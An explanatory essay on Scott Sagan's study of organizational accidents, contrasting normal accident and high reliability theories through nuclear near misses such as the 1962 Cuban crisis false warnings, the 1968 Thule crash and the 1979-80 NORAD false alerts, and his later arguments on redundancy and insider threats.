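# Scott Sagan on organizational accidents, nuclear command and the risks of AI

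## Scott Sagan and two theories of accidents in dangerous organizations

Scott Sagan is a political scientist at Stanford University who studies nuclear weapons and the organizations that control them. When he began his research on accidents, many scholars and officials trusted nuclear weapons because their safety record appeared excellent. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan challenged that trust with formerly classified American records, which contained a series of close calls. He asked whether any organization, however well run, can operate a dangerous technology for decades without a disaster. Two schools of research had given opposite answers, and Sagan used the nuclear record to test them. Writers on artificial intelligence have since taken up the same theories.

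Sagan worked from 1984 to 1986 for the Organization of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Pentagon staff that serves the heads of the American armed forces, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2026). He was first special assistant to the director and then a consultant on nuclear policy. He has taught at Stanford since 1987, and he was co-director of its Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) from 1998 to 2011. CISAC's current profile of him, *Scott D. Sagan*, lists him as a professor of political science and a senior fellow there. Most of his work on accidents came earlier. According to CISAC's September 2026 notice, *Scott Sagan named Inaugural Harry Frank Guggenheim Fellow for Nuclear Ethics*, he has turned toward the ethics of war over the past decade and is writing a book on ethics and nuclear weapons.

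### Normal accident theory

The pessimistic school began with Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. His normal accident theory holds that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that parts of a system affect one another in ways its designers and operators did not foresee and cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that steps follow one another so quickly or rigidly that there is little time or slack to stop a failure from spreading.

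Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his own theory, explains both properties with ordinary cases. A chemical plant may save fuel by using waste heat from one part of its process to warm an earlier or later part. A fault in one unit can then show up as a strange temperature in another, where the operators have no reason to look for its cause. A breakdown in the middle of an assembly line does not interfere with a station near the end in this way. A complex system can still be loosely coupled. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but someone can stand in for an absent teacher, students can take courses in a different order, and a dean can withdraw a bad decision. A dam is simple and very tightly coupled, so when part of it gives way, the failure is easy to understand but may be impossible to stop. Perrow expects what he calls system accidents only in systems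 that are both complex and tightly coupled, where small failures can combine to defeat the safeguards and baffle the people in charge. He puts nuclear power plants and military early warning in this group.

Three Mile Island is Perrow's model case. Four things went wrong, three of which had happened before. The fourth was the failure of a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of the four alone. Together, they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made the situation worse by doing what they had been trained to do. More than half of the reactor core melted. Perrow credits a newcomer, who arrived about two hours into the accident, with the insight that saved the rest.

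Perrow calls system accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, however rare. He thinks they are far less common than what he calls component failure accidents, which people could have prevented. He counts even the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl as preventable, because designers, managers and workers had all made large mistakes. But greater effort cannot eliminate system accidents, so he concludes that societies should abandon or scale back some technologies with catastrophic potential, or redesign them with simpler interactions and looser coupling.

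### High reliability theory

The optimistic school started from a puzzle that Perrow's argument had raised. In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, all at the University of California, Berkeley, noticed that some organizations rarely failed even though they had every reason to. According to *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (Bourrier 2011), they first studied the federal air traffic control system, the power operations of the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric, and peacetime flight operations on two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. They later added the utility's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Over three years the researchers joined the carriers for five to ten days at a time. One might work on deck while another watched the bridge and a third learned how to launch and recover aircraft in the tower.

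Roberts writes in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that the early research found decisions followed the hierarchy in routine work but passed to whoever had the expertise in an emergency, regardless of rank. Training was continuous. Carrier crews used a buddy system, in which a second sailor watched the first, and twenty different communication devices, from radios to sound-powered phones.

High reliability theory grew from such observations. It holds that well-designed and well-managed organizations can run hazardous technology almost without serious failure. In a passage from his book reproduced in the online essay *High reliability organizations*, Sagan credits the theory's supporters with a more modest view than a naive faith in human reason. He writes that they believe good design and management let an organization make up for its members' weaknesses, and so act more rationally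 than any of them could alone.

The researchers chose organizations that already performed well and described what they saw, which limits what the studies can prove. They didn't include organizations with the same habits and worse records, so it remains unclear whether the buddy systems and constant training produced the safety. Roberts acknowledges that most researchers in the field still select cases by outcome.

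### Four disagreements

Sagan reduced the dispute to four questions. The table follows *Origens dos acidentes*, a Portuguese teaching summary of the book's first chapter.

| Question | High reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Can leaders put safety first? | Yes. Leaders who make safety the priority can get the whole organization to share it. | Safety is one of several goals, and they compete. |
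| Does redundancy help? | Yes. Duplication and overlap make a reliable system out of unreliable parts. | Backups add to interactive complexity and can cause accidents. |
| Do decentralized decisions and a strong culture work? | People close to a problem respond quickly and flexibly. A culture of reliability, constant operations and training keep them ready. | Complexity calls for decentralization and tight coupling for centralization. Military discipline clashes with democratic values, and nobody can train for events that nobody has imagined. |
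| Do organizations learn from error? | Yes, by trial and error, with help from anticipation and simulation. | Denial of responsibility, poor reporting and rewritten history cripple learning. |

Sagan later made a separate argument about redundancy, meaning backup parts, people or procedures. The question about decentralization rests on a dilemma that Perrow described. In a tightly coupled system, events move fast and only people at the top of the organization can see the whole, so they ought to make the decisions. But when a system is complex, decisions ought to be local, because only the operators on the spot can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. A system that is both tightly coupled and complex needs central and local control at once, and Perrow doubts that any organization can provide both.

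The Berkeley researchers' apparent counterexample was that even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier can call off a landing. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues explain in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that this example is limited, because the sailor can only call landings off, and doing so is almost always safe when the sky around a carrier is usually empty. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing may come close to another aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Local authority works well where there is a safe state to retreat to and everyone knows what it is.

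### What Sagan added to Perrow

In Sagan's reading, high reliability theory treats an organization as a closed, rational system with consistent goals and good protection against outside interference. Sagan drew instead on the "garbage can" model of James March and others, in which an organization has inconsistent goals, technology that its members only partly understand, and participants who come and go as decisions are made. The organization then matches solutions to problems almost at random, depending on who is present and what else is going on.

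Sagan's larger addition to the theory was politics, and Perrow credits him with bringing in group interests. Many organizations run a nuclear arsenal together, and by Perrow's account Sagan found that their separate interests made training ineffective and often kept them from learning from accidents. The lessons they did draw could be harmful. Production pressures and "macho" values took priority over safety.

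Learning suffers most, because the person who reports an accident may be blamed for it, and a superior who passes the report upward admits to a failure under his or her command. Both have reason to soften the report or withhold it. Leaders then see a better record than the real one and may come to remember a narrow escape as proof that their safeguards work. In Perrow's purest cases, accidents happen even though nobody has done anything seriously wrong. Sagan adds a reason to expect that organizations will also fail to fix faults they have already encountered.

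A later study, *Risky Information* (Mascini, 1998), found this distortion in 208 reports of accidents and near-accidents that employees of an ordinary factory wrote between 1990 and 1995. In one case, a man had cut himself on glass in a scrap box. A supervisor mentioned the poor light and called him blameless, while a higher-ranking employee wrote that searching through scrap boxes was forbidden. Across all the reports, employees judged people from other departments more harshly than the colleagues they worked with. They were also milder when an event had left visible damage, which is when their judgment could have consequences for a colleague. Working distance, rank and consequences together explained about 40 percent of the variation in harshness.

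Mascini counts this in favor of normal accident theory. But it supports Sagan's political part of the theory much more than Perrow's structural part, since loyalty among coworkers would also distort reports in a simple, loosely coupled factory. It is also weak evidence about a nuclear force, because it comes from a single civilian plant.

Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, makes a criticism that involves the same gap between politics and structure and applies directly to Sagan. He argues that attempts to extend Perrow's theory with interest groups and power end up replacing it. If rivalry and fear of blame explain why organizations repeat their mistakes, complexity and coupling may add little to the explanation. Perrow's answer is that risky systems magnify the effects of group interests and limited rationality, so normal safety efforts achieve less there. He may well be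 right, but showing this would require comparing risky organizations with ordinary ones, and *The Limits of Safety* examines a single arsenal.

### Objections and replies

The Berkeley researchers thought Sagan had misdescribed their work. In a 1994 symposium on the book in the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management*, La Porte and Rochlin objected that they had never promised error-free operation in their research and that the two theories were not rivals. Mascini notes that the participants disputed whether Sagan had stated high reliability theory correctly.

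The record favors the Berkeley group on several points. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1998), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, describe the idea that such accidents are normal as apparently "as well grounded in experience as in theory". Bourrier quotes Rochlin in 1993 regretting that "high reliability" implied an absolute standard of performance, and he thought "reliability-seeking" might have been a better term. Sagan's high reliability theory relies on trial and error, whereas Rochlin's criteria describe organizations that avoid it in their main tasks because they might not survive the first mistake. Confidence in trial and error was closer to Aaron Wildavsky's book *Searching for Safety*, which the Berkeley group was reluctant to follow, so Sagan seems to have grouped authors who disagreed with one another into one school.

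The dispute predates Sagan, however. Bourrier finds arguments against Perrow in the group's earlier papers, although she credits Sagan with launching the public debate and with the labels "optimistic" and "pessimistic". Even if nobody ever promised perfection, his four questions still need answers, including whether an extra warning system makes a nuclear force safer. Sagan's contribution to the symposium, which his *Curriculum Vitae* lists as "Toward a Political Theory of Organizational Reliability", emphasized politics. The dispute has continued beyond its first participants' exchange. Haavik (2021) reports in *Debates and politics in safety science* that its core arguments have barely changed and that critics still doubt whether the schools differ in their basic assumptions.

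Leveson and colleagues, who approach the subject from engineering, fault both schools for confusing reliability with safety. Reliability is the probability that a component does what its specification requires, over time and under given conditions, while safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. The Mars Polar Lander, for example, crashed even though every component worked. Its legs produced stray signals when they unfolded during the descent, as engineers knew they would. The software treated the signals as a touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines. High reliability theorists miss such cases because they assume that reliable people and parts add up to a safe system, and Perrow misses them because he defines an accident as a kind of failure.

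This criticism applies less to Sagan. Reliability and safety are clearly different in a nuclear force, since the weapons must work when a legitimate order comes and must never go off without one. A step that makes launch more certain can make an accident more likely. His claim that safety competes with other goals already allows for that conflict, even if he kept the word "reliability" for his own theory.

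Most of the engineers' other criticisms are of Perrow. His theory implies that industries with high complexity and tight coupling should have the worst safety records, but commercial aircraft, which he ranks high on both, crash very rarely, and mining, which he ranks low, has always been dangerous. Leveson and colleagues blame his loose definitions and his grading of whole industries when the designs within them vary. They also object that he treats redundancy as the only way to make a system safe, when engineers can remove a hazard altogether or loosen the coupling. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) criticize the Berkeley studies too, in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the airspace into separate sectors and kept aircraft far apart. This makes it loosely coupled, so its good record is not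 evidence against Perrow.

Most of this does not apply to Sagan, because he does not rank industries. But he does adopt the premise that nuclear command and control (the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which a state uses its weapons or prevents their use) is complex and tightly coupled. If the engineers are right, those are features of particular designs, which governments can change, so an accident would be inevitable only if the arsenal stayed as it was.

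Critics also charge that no evidence could refute normal accident theory. It predicts that an accident will happen eventually but not when, so a decade without one does not count against it. Perrow strengthened this charge in a footnote, which Leveson and colleagues reprint. He admitted that he might have inferred the coupling and complexity of some systems from a rough idea of how often they had accidents, and he asked others to test the scheme on new cases with stricter concepts. He later cited work by Wolf and Berniker that measured both properties in chemical plants, which he believed supported his theory. High reliability theory has a similar weakness. Roberts once proposed identifying high reliability organizations by asking how often they could have failed catastrophically but did not. An organization would qualify if the answer was tens of thousands of times. Dulac and colleagues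 reply that by this definition it is hard to think of an organization with low reliability.

Sagan's research design partly answers the charge that normal accident theory cannot be tested. He chose a case in which the theory should do badly. No accidental nuclear war had ever happened, American leaders gave its prevention high priority, and the armed forces could isolate, train and discipline their members as few civilian employers can. According to *Origens dos acidentes*, he then looked for situations in which the two theories led to different predictions, used Perrow's theory to work out where and when trouble should have arisen, and searched the records for it there. He would have been proved wrong if the archives had contained candid reports and lessons that commanders had applied. His claims about how organizations behave are therefore testable, but his claim that disaster must come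 eventually is as hard to refute as Perrow's.

He also saw a catch-22 in using near misses, events that could have led to a disaster but did not, as evidence. Each one shows that the system came close to failing and that something stopped it. Leveson and colleagues make the same observation about the incidents he collected, which can be read as evidence of luck or of strong defenses. Which reading is right depends on what stopped each incident and whether the organization afterward admitted what had gone wrong and fixed it, not on the number of incidents.

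## The archival evidence: near misses in the US nuclear forces, 1962-1980

No American nuclear weapon had exploded by accident or without authorization when Sagan began his research, so he considered the arsenal a hard case for normal accident theory. He wanted to know whether the armed forces had achieved that record through good design or had "merely been extremely lucky". Purcell, in a review also titled *The Limits of Safety*, names Sagan's main tests as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the crash of a B-52 bomber near Thule in Greenland, and the warning system of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defense command. Sagan then used later events, such as the nuclear alert of 1973, to judge what the military had learned.

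How much Sagan found depended on which records he read. *Operation Falling Leaves* (Kelly, 2012) reproduces long passages, taken from Sagan's book, about the emergency radars that the Air Force pointed at Cuba. The official after-action reports recorded no serious false warning and recommended setting up the same system in any future crisis. On their own, these reports would have supported high reliability theory. But Sagan also used the operators' log books, unit histories and interviews with participants, and found at least three false warnings.

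Sagan looked where he expected trouble. The incidents he found show what can go wrong, but they are not a representative sample, so no one can use them to calculate how often such incidents happen.

### Cuba, October 1962

Late on 25 October 1962, a guard at the air defense center in Duluth, Minnesota, fired at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear. The shooting set off sabotage alarms at other bases. Sagan told the Minnesota news site Racket in *The Duluth Bear That Could've Blown Up the World* (2021) that a wiring mistake at Volk Field in Wisconsin set off the klaxon that meant a Soviet attack. Pilots there started the engines of their interceptors, fighters that carried nuclear missiles for use against bombers. One pilot, Dan Barry, remembered "almost expecting to see inbound nuclear missiles". A commander telephoned Duluth, learned that there was no attack, and drove onto the runway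 with his lights flashing to stop the planes.

The Air Defense Command's own historians, McMullen, Volan and colleagues, give a slightly different account in *The Air Defense Command in the Cuban Crisis*. They write that the klaxon went off at Duluth and that the 11th Fighter Interceptor Squadron, unable to identify the signal, ordered its alert aircraft to take off. The squadron recalled them before any left the ground, and Duluth changed its klaxon system. This account does not mention wiring at Volk Field. The two accounts may describe parts of one event, because the squadron had moved some of its aircraft to Volk two days earlier. Either way, crews mistook a sabotage alarm for a much more serious one, and someone caught the mistake in time.

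Nobody had foreseen that a guard's shot in one state could send nuclear-armed fighters toward takeoff. The emergency had also put those fighters in unfamiliar places. Planners had expected Volk Field, an Air National Guard base, only to refuel aircraft for a few hours, and the door of its one hangar was eighteen inches too low for the tail of an F-106. Meanwhile the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, had scattered bombers to several fields in the region with little or no warning. McMullen and colleagues add that the regional air defense headquarters lacked some of the route information it needed to give SAC's bombers safe passage. Interceptor pilots who took off believing that war had begun might therefore have met American bombers they could not identify. Sagan says that even then it "would've been many steps to all-out nuclear war".

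I think the bear story supports Perrow's half of the theory, on unforeseen interactions, much more than Sagan's half, because the base found the fault and fixed it.

A less famous case in the same history fits Sagan's argument better. The continental air defense commander ordered crews ferrying nuclear weapons between bases to remove the cartridge that let a pilot drop the weapon in an emergency. Air Force safety rules required the cartridge to be in place. The 28th Air Division protested and told its units to stop the flights, but its superiors replied that the Joint Chiefs had approved the order, and the flights went ahead. After the crisis, the division and the regional headquarters made conflicting recommendations, and the matter was still unresolved at the end of the year.

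When the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, all its missile warning radars faced north, toward the Soviet Union. The Air Force hastily turned three other radars south, beginning with one at Moorestown, New Jersey, on 24 October. Two days later a missile appeared on the Moorestown screens. The operators expected at most five minutes' warning before an impact in the southern United States, and they took a few minutes to see that this missile was heading southeast, away from the country. It was an American Titan II on a test flight from Florida. The Pentagon had already postponed one launch for fear of alarming the Soviet and Cuban forces, but apparently nobody had considered that a launch might alarm the operators of the new American radar.

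An officer flew to Florida to explain the problem, and by the next day the test center had changed its procedure for announcing launches. In the passages Kelly reproduces, Sagan credits the Air Force with rapid organizational learning and notes that the single radar had distinguished a friendly missile from a hostile one without any backup.

On the morning of 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators at Moorestown were running a test tape that simulated an attack from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon, according to Sagan's book. They reported to NORAD that a missile was on its way to Florida. The backup radar at Laredo, Texas, did not start work until that night, so it could not contradict them. The alarm ended only when the predicted moment of impact passed and nothing exploded. That was a poor safeguard, because anyone who wanted to get bombers off the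 ground before impact would have had to act before the report was disproved. This incident gives normal accident theory its strongest support of any in the crisis, because two harmless events coincided and the operators could not tell what they were seeing.

Other commands took similar risks. At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, crews rushed the first Minuteman missiles onto alert, and officers tampered with missiles so they could launch them without orders, according to the book's description at Lex Books. On 27 October, which Blanton (2022), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60*, calls the most dangerous day of the crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed over Siberia and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, SAC put nuclear warheads on nine of the test missiles, then fired a tenth on a test flight in keeping with its peacetime schedule.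 Hagerty (1996) points out that the Soviets could have known about the warheads and mistaken the test for an attack.

### Thule, 1968

SAC kept a bomber in the air near Thule to watch over the warning radar there. If headquarters lost contact with the radar, the crew could look to see whether a Soviet strike had destroyed it or a cable had failed. The arrangement had already proved useful on 24 November 1961, when SAC lost all its links to NORAD and the warning radars at once. Because the lines were supposed to be independent, an attack seemed a real possibility, and bomber crews across the United States started their engines. According to the Canadian Pugwash Group's *20 mishaps that might have started a nuclear war*, SAC reached a B-52 near Thule by radio, and its crew then contacted the radar station. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Threatening Coincidence* attributes the outage to one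 telephone switch in Colorado. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which a single cause disables several supposedly independent safeguards at once.

On 21 January 1968, a fire broke out aboard the B-52 on this duty. The crew bailed out, and the aircraft, which was carrying four hydrogen bombs, crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

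Sagan asked what headquarters would have seen if the bomber had crashed into the radar instead, or if one of the bombs had produced a nuclear explosion nearby. Headquarters would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same time. SAC had put the bomber there to help it recognize an attack, and it would have taken this loss of contact for one. Its planners had thought of the aircraft as an observer and overlooked the danger that an aircraft carrying hydrogen bombs posed to the radar it was watching.

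Civilian leaders did not know enough to spot the problem. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had tried to end the airborne alert in 1966, which would have saved $123 million a year, but accepted a compromise of four bombers a day. According to MiGFlug's *Thule 1968*, SAC kept one of the four over Thule and decided that the civilian authorities did not need to know.

The case illustrates interactive complexity well but is a rather weak example of a near miss, because no warning center received a false alarm and the frightening chain of events did not happen. The location of the crash, which was luck, and the design of the bombs prevented it. A high reliability theorist can fairly claim the bomb design as a success, but later work at the government's Sandia Laboratory makes that success less comforting. Documents published by the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington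 University, show that Sandia's studies in the mid-1970s identified four weapon systems for urgent review because of concerns about accidental nuclear detonation.

### NORAD, 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, warning screens falsely showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America. The same picture reached SAC and the Pentagon's command center. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. NORAD had been testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation had somehow passed into the live display. A test tape had confused the operators at Moorestown in a similar way in 1962.

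NORAD's officers had seen the danger of testing on the live system. They had asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of funds, according to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012). After the incident, newspapers relying on Pentagon briefings wrongly reported that an employee had loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD's commander later conceded that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. In March 1980 he wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that he was unsure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it, but that "stringent safeguards" would now prevent a repetition.

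A minor false alert followed on 28 May, and a serious one on 3 June. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reconstructed the second for the Senate Armed Services Committee in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). At about 2:26 a.m., they write, a display at SAC headquarters showed two submarine-launched missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose staff saw nothing, and the SAC duty controller sent the bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared and then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles too.

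The error arose in messages meant to make the system more dependable. NORAD sent filler messages to the other command posts around the clock to show that the lines were open. They had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip began changing some of the zeros to twos at random. Only NORAD could have recognized the error at once, but it had no display of its own outgoing messages.

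Officers at every command post decided within minutes that the data were false. The satellites and radars had detected no launch, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. The first check was deliberately built into the system. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor and radars track the missile itself, so a single fault is unlikely to cause false readings in both. This is the best evidence for high reliability theory in Sagan's three cases. Even so, some procedures continued automatically, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

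Three days later, engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and it sent out another false warning of an attack. A White House memorandum of 6 June 1980, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack*, notes that some SAC crews again started their engines.

In a famous story, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, took a call at three in the morning about some 250 incoming missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200, and he was a minute from telephoning the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive, following a memoir by Robert Gates, dated the calls to November 1979. Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980, which fits the hour better.

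After each false alarm, NORAD fixed what had just failed. No fighters took off in June 1980, so someone had learned from November 1979. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), describes a $16 million test facility away from the live computers and a new format for the line checks. NORAD also gained a display of its outgoing messages, and SAC's duty officers were told to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' before sending crews to their aircraft. These repairs were sensible, but the money for separate testing came only after a false attack had reached the screens, and the safeguards of March 1980 did not address the filler messages. Officials who blamed only a wrong tape or a cheap chip had little reason to look further, and Sagan's political argument predicts this failure to learn. The GAO testified in 1985 that false events had still not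 stopped.

### How much the near misses prove

Hart and Goldwater drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts, writing that the electronic part of the system had erred, the human part had corrected it, and "the total system worked properly". Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer data. A more recent commentator at Warrior Maven cites the senators' findings to argue that claims of a near miss in 1980 are greatly exaggerated.

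The political scientist Bradley Thayer argued in a 1994 review essay in *Security Studies* that Sagan and like-minded authors had overstated the risk of inadvertent nuclear war. Sagan replied in the same journal with "Organized for Accidents". The dispute is hard to settle because both sides can accept that every incident happened and still disagree about the risk. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his book, Sagan's answer to the optimists is that circumstances helped. If the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political confrontation, officers might have been quicker to launch bombers, or worse.

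Some incidents support Sagan's argument better than others. In June 1980 a safeguard that engineers had designed for the purpose worked, and it would probably have worked in a crisis too. The false warning at Moorestown on 28 October 1962 came during the Cuban missile crisis, when the second radar was not yet working, and only the passage of time showed that it was false. Counting both incidents as cases in which the safeguards worked hides this difference.

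The long record without an accidental nuclear war is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the risk is the same every year, call it *p*, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of getting through 80 years without such a war is (1 − *p*)^80. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.037. So 80 years without an accidental nuclear war rule out, at the 95 percent level, only yearly risks above roughly 3.7 percent, which is one such war every 27 years on average. When Sagan published in 1993, the record covered 48 years, and the same calculation gave about 6 percent.

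The calculation does not show that the danger is high, because a risk of zero fits the record just as well. It also makes the crude assumptions that the risk is the same every year and that the years are independent. October 1962 was surely more dangerous than an ordinary October, and if the risk varies, 3.7 percent is an upper limit only on the average annual risk and is of little use for estimating the risk in the next crisis. The years are not truly independent either, since a fault in a warning system can persist for a decade.

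The same arithmetic applies to the claim that the safeguards worked every time. If ten comparable false alarms all end harmlessly, the chance of any one ending in disaster could still be as high as 26 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences held between January 1979 and June 1980 to evaluate possible threats to North America, all of which ended safely. Treating these as comparable would lower the limit to about 2 percent. But none of them took place during a confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis, so they are weak evidence of how officers would handle a false warning during one. Sagan needs only a few false warnings from such a crisis to show that the danger was real, though he would need many more to estimate its size.

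Campbell Craig, a historian of international relations, accepted Sagan's evidence in 2012 but criticized his advice. Sagan had recommended that nuclear states improve their command systems and that the world discourage new states from acquiring the bomb. Craig argued that these aims conflict. A government that spends billions on modernizing its arsenal signals that it intends to keep it, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges the nuclear powers to work toward disarmament, and other states will see less and less reason to forgo nuclear weapons. Craig concluded that if organizations are bound to have an accident eventually, better management only postpones it, and the lasting remedy is a world government strong enough to prevent rearmament.

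The first part of Craig's argument is persuasive against his own example, an $85 billion renewal of the American arsenal, but much less so against the repairs in Sagan's cases. Telling a radar crew about a test launch, or changing the format of a line check, signals nothing to Brazil or Iran. The second part follows only if the risk cannot be reduced to an acceptable level, and the near misses do not establish that. In the book, Sagan had dismissed abolition as unworkable because states could rearm in secret. By 2021 he was telling Racket that the nuclear powers should move "slowly but surely and safely" toward an agreement to give up their weapons.

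## Later arguments: backup systems, learning and new nuclear states

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States quickly added guards at its nuclear facilities, and experts urged Congress to add more. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that the extra guards could make a site less secure. He had found the same danger in the archives. The bomber that SAC sent to watch over the Thule radar could have caused the false alarm it was meant to prevent. The article turned that case into a general argument about redundancy. By then Sagan had also applied his theory to countries that built nuclear weapons after the superpowers, in a long debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz.

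### How backups backfire

A backup can introduce a common-mode failure. Sagan's example, which Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces, is the number of engines on a large airliner. An extra engine may keep the aircraft flying if the others stop, but it could also catch fire and destroy them. For illustration, Sagan assumed that 40 percent of engine failures would be destructive in this way. He writes that Boeing made a similar calculation for its 777 and concluded that two engines would be safer than three or more. Similarly, each guard added at a nuclear site increases the chance of hiring someone who secretly works for the attackers.

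Backups can also make people careless. Engineers developed redundancy theory for parts that are unaware of one another, but guards know they have colleagues and may leave the work to them. Sagan calls this social shirking. People who feel protected also take more risks, which he calls overcompensation. He cites research finding that child poisonings rose after laws required childproof caps on aspirin bottles, because parents stopped putting the bottles away in the medicine cabinet.

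Sagan attributes the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 to overcompensation. A rubber ring sealed a joint in the booster rocket, with a second ring as backup, and engineers at the rocket's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, feared that cold weather would make the first ring slower to seal. Four senior managers at the company supported a delay until a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. The cold stiffened both rings. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had blamed "the normalization of deviance", in which NASA came to accept risky operations unless someone could prove them extremely unsafe. Sagan objects that she does not explain why nobody insisted on more data or on waiting for a warmer afternoon. The managers' recollections support him, but they also fit Vaughan's account, since NASA had formally classed the second ring as a backup.

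### Two illustrative calculations

The numbers in both examples are invented. Suppose that two safeguards each fail 1 time in 100. If their failures are independent, both fail together 1 time in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables both. That shared cause occurs with probability 0.001, and the remaining independent failures coincide with probability 0.009 × 0.009, or 0.000081. Both safeguards then fail together with probability 0.001081, or roughly 1 time in 930.

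The second safeguard is still worth having, because one alone would fail 1 time in 100. But a third with the same weakness would reduce the failure rate only to about 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in a million if all three were independent. Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004) reach a similar view in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*. They write that redundant components rarely fail independently, since the same external loads may act on them, but that a backup does generally lower the probability of system failure.

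The other example is closer to Sagan's worry about guards. Each guard has a 0.1 probability of missing an outside attacker and a 0.001 probability of being a hostile insider. The attack fails if at least one guard notices the attacker, but a single insider is enough to cause a disaster.

| Guards | All miss the attacker | At least one insider | Total risk (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
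| 2 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.0040 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.004 | 0.0041 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 |

Total risk is lowest with three guards and rises slightly with a fourth. The table assumes that an outside attack is certain. If the chance of an attack is only 1 in 10, two guards are best.

### When redundancy still pays

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, replied to Sagan in the same issue of the journal *Risk Analysis*. His *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) accepted that guards affect one another but pointed out that a larger force has defenses against traitors that a small one lacks. It can require two people to be present wherever one could cause a catastrophe, as the United States does in handling nuclear weapons. Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule. In the example above, if disaster requires two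 insiders instead of one, and insiders turn up independently, the best number of guards rises from three to six and the total risk falls from 0.004 to about 0.000016. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan's later collection of real cases, includes the 1984 killing of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi by two of her own bodyguards.

Bunn also showed that the best number of guards depends heavily on how much shirking is assumed. In Sagan's model, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards then do best, at 84 percent, and six are useless. Bunn instead assumed that each additional guard cuts everyone's effectiveness by 15 percent of its current value. Five guards then do best, at about 92 percent. With cuts of 5 percent, protection rises to nearly 100 percent and stays there well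 past fifteen guards.

No public data could show which curve was right. Bunn cited interviews in which guards at some power plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they were hopelessly outgunned. Reinforcements might make such guards braver. But he also found signs that plants had responded to the new rules after 2001 by lengthening shifts and rushing background checks, which supports Sagan. Bunn suggested gathering data from the mock attacks that plants already stage with equipment similar to laser tag, although guards who know they are being tested are less likely to shirk.

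Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested the three mechanisms in a computer simulation. Infiltration reversed the security gains from hiring more guards, shirking made the reversal worse, and overcompensation could not cause a reversal by itself. However, the simulation held the organization's capacity to supervise its guards constant as their number grew, so the result is mainly a warning against hiring guards faster than the organization can check them. In *Insider Threats* (2017), a recorded CISAC panel discussion, Sagan recalled that his exchange with Bunn had made both men see how little good empirical work existed on insiders.

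Redundancy is most useful when the backup fails for different reasons from the original and cannot cause the disaster itself. Satellites and radars that detect different signs of a missile launch nearly meet both conditions, and they helped NORAD's officers reject the false warning of June 1980. An extra bomber carrying hydrogen bombs is a much worse backup because it can cause a nuclear disaster itself.

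### Why organizations draw the wrong lessons

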